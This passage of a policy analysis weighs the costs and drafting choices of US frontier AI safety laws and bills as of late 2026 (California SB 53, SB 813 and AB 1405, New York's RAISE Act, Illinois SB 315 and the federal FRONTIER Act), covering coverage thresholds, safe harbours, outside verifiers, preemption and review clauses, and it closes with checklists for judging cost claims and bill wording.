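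The example leaves out the government's own spending, which may exceed the cost of all the companies' hours. New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* in the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua. Spending that much every year would add about one percentage point to the break-even reduction, though part of the money is for computer systems the state has to build only once. If New York recovered all of it from six developers in equal shares, each would pay about $1.7 million. An analyst should count either the budget or these charges, since including both would count the same money twice.

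It also leaves out any harm above the statutes' $1 billion threshold for property damage. For a $100 billion disaster, every break-even figure falls by a factor of 100, so with the four-week delay included, the law would only need to cut the disaster's probability by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. A legislator's guess about the size of the disaster can therefore affect the result more than the disputed number of compliance hours.

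### The laws and bills in December 2026

By December 2026, a drafter could borrow from several American texts. California added two on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models, according to the office of Senator McNerney, its author. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive).

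In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a summary by Samp, Tobey and colleagues for the law firm DLA Piper, lists transparency duties, compulsory third-party audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties among its provisions. Its drafters split it into separate bills rather than filing it as one, to avoid sending it through as many as eight House committees, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

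That bill was still changing in late November. Trahan published a summary of a new version on 19 November but had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so without a vote by early January, someone will have to reintroduce this one in a Congress that Democrats control. Anyone estimating the cost of "the federal AI bill" should specify which of these versions they mean.

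| Text | Status in December 2026 | Outside check on developers | Large unknown in its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | How detailed a framework must be |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts 1 January 2027; registration open | No audit, but a university centre will help review frameworks | Each developer's share of the new office's costs |
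| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; first duties start 1 January 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Auditors' fees |
| California SB 813 | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary verification | How many developers take part |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | Registry of auditors | What registration adds to auditors' fees |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | Compulsory third-party audits | Which parts Congress passes, if any |
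| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Yearly audits, and continuing assessment of the largest developers | The final text and the supply of licensed verifiers |

### Choosing whom to cover

A revenue threshold makes a law's total cost easier to predict because it fixes the number of firms covered. It also spares small companies, for which a few hundred thousand dollars could be a serious expense. But it can leave out a firm that could do as much harm as those it covers. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the value of Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab, at $32 billion. The lab could train a frontier model long before its revenue reached $500 million, and until then it would escape the heavier duties in all three states.

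A test based on spending would cover a lab that spends heavily but earns little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes to cover any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million in the past year. The FRONTIER Act's top tier tests both revenue and spending. It covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Requiring both limits the most expensive duties to a few firms, but it would exclude a lab with high spending and low revenue.

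Fixed thresholds also go out of date. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, feared that its threshold would come to cover routine AI development while missing smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous. Letting an agency change the threshold solves that problem, but developers then can't be sure what the law will require of them in three years. A sensible compromise is to let the agency change the threshold but apply each change only to models whose training begins at least a year later.

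In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Bronwyn Howell (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that frontier developers can't be expected to manage risk alone, and that managing it in the industries that use AI is just as important. Her view is close to Rinehart's point that the best safeguards lie outside the model. Shifting rules to those industries could easily raise total compliance costs, though. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper warns that rules on the uses of AI can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. Compliance by six developers at $1.11 million each costs $6.7 million, but compliance by 50,000 hospitals, banks and employers at only $1,000 each would cost $50 million.

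### How detailed a framework should be

Letting developers write their own frameworks keeps costs fairly predictable, since each firm knows what it has promised. The effect on risk depends on how much detail the law demands. A framework could state only that the company tests its models for biological risks before release, which almost any testing would satisfy. A more detailed one might name the tests, the score that counts as dangerous, the safeguards that must follow, and the executive who decides. It takes longer to write and contains more commitments the company could breach, but it lets an official check whether the company has complied.

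In their November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which acting too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They favor SB 53 because it lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. On that reasoning, the law should require enough detail to show whether a safeguard worked, because officials would learn nothing from a statement like "We test for biological risks," however little it cost to write.

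John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for AEI, where Rinehart also works. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Rinehart saw much of the RAISE Act as regulatory theatre. They may disagree partly because Bailey was writing about the enacted laws and Rinehart about a bill with a release ban and much larger fines. But they also differ on the value of disclosure. Bailey's position is stronger there, because outsiders need evidence to judge a company's safeguards, though someone has to read what the companies publish.

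A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York's AI office review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A drafter who wants detail without exposing companies' trade secrets could require them to publish their commitments and send their test methods to such a centre in confidence.

### Safe harbours and outside verifiers

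For a duty to test a model adequately, a safe harbour might read as follows:

> A developer that tests a model under the 2027 edition of the named standard has met this duty, unless it knew of a serious danger that the standard does not cover. This clause expires after two years.

The clause lowers legal costs but may raise testing costs, since nearly every firm will follow the standard even where a cheaper method would do. Its effect on risk depends on the quality of the standard, and this is the main problem for frontier AI because good tests are still scarce. The exception for known dangers stops a firm from using a weak standard as an excuse, and the expiry date means that someone must review the standard.

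Legislators can also ask an outside body to judge each case. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the verifiers under California's SB 813 as "effectively super-auditors" that can assess whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Participation is voluntary, so the law doesn't force any developer to pay for it. If a later law or a court treated a good assessment as evidence of reasonable care, SB 813 would work more like a safe harbour, and developers would have much more reason to take part.

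The FRONTIER Act would make this kind of judgement compulsory for its top tier. As Amuse on X describes the bill, a licensed verifier would decide whether a developer's framework, followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is the kind of risk-focused rule Rinehart wanted, except that the developer would get an answer from a specialist instead of waiting for a judge to rule after a disaster. If the verifier's approval carries weight in court, this would address much of the objection to vague rules.

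Companies would have to pay the verifier's fee and, more seriously, wait for the verification. California's economists allowed $362,500 for a large firm's cybersecurity audit. At that rate, six audits would cost about $2.2 million a year and add 0.22 points to the break-even figure. A shortage of verifiers, the bigger concern raised in the newsletter, could delay a company for months. Based on the four-week example above, a month's delay would cost six companies roughly ten times as much as the audits. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to examine the verifier market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence, which might reveal a shortage but would not fix it.

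In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) considers the draft's third-party assessment more onerous than the European Union's AI Act, which lets manufacturers declare that their own products conform. He acknowledges that the EU treats general-purpose AI separately, so the comparison has little bearing on frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must approve private verifiers and keep the power to act when they fail. A safe harbour that stopped the state from acting on a known danger would not meet these conditions.

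### Guidance from the regulator

Besides saving firms legal fees, guidance can reduce risk, because firms may not report what they aren't sure they have to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, under the act. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. The estimated cost of a vague reporting duty can therefore be low because firms aren't reporting incidents it was meant to cover.

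New York relies heavily on its regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries that large developers must file, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Such guidance can clarify existing duties, but the department can also add reporting duties by regulation, which can make future compliance costs harder to predict. A drafter can limit this uncertainty by requiring the department to publish, with each new duty, an estimate of the hours needed to comply and worked examples of incidents that count and incidents that don't.

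### Accepting another state's filing

A developer that has written one framework should not have to rewrite it for each state. The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so a clause accepting another state's filing would give up little safety. It would also make the overlap between the laws explicit, so analysts would not have to guess how much of the work is new. The accepting state could still ask for anything missing and impose its own fines.

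Incident reports are harder to share because the states' deadlines differ. A national company will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere. Governments also need a secure way to send each other confidential documents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use a platform that financial regulators already have. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) mentions an option to defer to federal law or guidance, but no federal frontier statute exists yet.

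Congress could create one set of duties by overriding state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. Trahan's November version sets a floor, overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The floor protects against a weak federal law, but it doesn't guarantee a single set of duties, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, it's unclear whether a 15-day deadline with a detailed report is stronger or weaker than a 72-hour deadline with a short one. If the statute doesn't settle such questions, companies will pay lawyers to argue about them.

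Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may well be true of state AI laws in general, but it is a poor argument against the frontier laws, because they apply to almost no small businesses.

### Phasing duties in and reviewing them

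Illinois requires its disclosure statement in 2027 but no audits until 2028. This delays outside checking by a year, but it gives auditors time to hire and developers time to learn from California and New York. If a state requires audits before it has decided who is qualified to perform them, companies may pay for work that they have to repeat. California put a registry and standards for auditors ahead of any compulsory frontier audit. A phased law should specify which condition must come first and what happens if it is late. Otherwise, a company may face a duty it cannot meet.

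Review clauses let legislators correct a bad estimate. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year based on technical developments, international standards and the views of interested groups (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). New York's AI office will publish a yearly report on incidents, model safety and recommended changes to the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Neither summary lists actual compliance costs as a subject of review, so reviewers in 2028 could still be relying on the chatbots' estimates.

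A law could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by requiring each large developer to report once a year, in confidence, the staff hours it spent on each duty, its payments to outside firms, and the number of days each duty delayed a release. If each report took 40 hours at $290 an hour, six companies would spend a total of about $70,000 a year, far less than the $550,000 that exact figures were worth in the earlier example. Companies would have some reason to exaggerate their costs, so an auditor should check a sample of reports against payroll records and invoices. The state should publish ranges instead of individual figures, because with only six companies even an average could reveal one company's costs.

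A review date is usually better than automatic expiry. A law that lapses after three years discourages companies from investing in good compliance systems, and the risk remains after the law expires. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objects to the federal three-year freeze on state laws for the related reason that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### A checklist

A estimate from CCIA shows why such cost figures need careful reading. In November 2025, the group's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so about 94 per cent of the estimated saving depends on a forecast of economic growth. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with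 frontier models.

For a cost claim, ask:

1. Which law does it describe, and which version?
2. Who pays, and how many of them are there?
3. What would those firms do without the law?
4. Do the hours come from records, interviews or guesses?
5. Do the items add up to the total, including over ten years?
6. Does it include audit fees, regulators' charges and delay, and does it count any of them twice?
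7. Would the decision be different at the other end of the range?

For the wording of a bill, ask:

1. Can a firm tell before it acts whether it is complying?
2. If not, who can give it an answer, how soon, and will a court respect that answer?
3. Could a firm comply fully and leave the risk as high as before?
4. Who can change the thresholds, and how much notice must they give?
5. Does work done for another government count?
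6. When will someone review the law, and will they know what it has cost?
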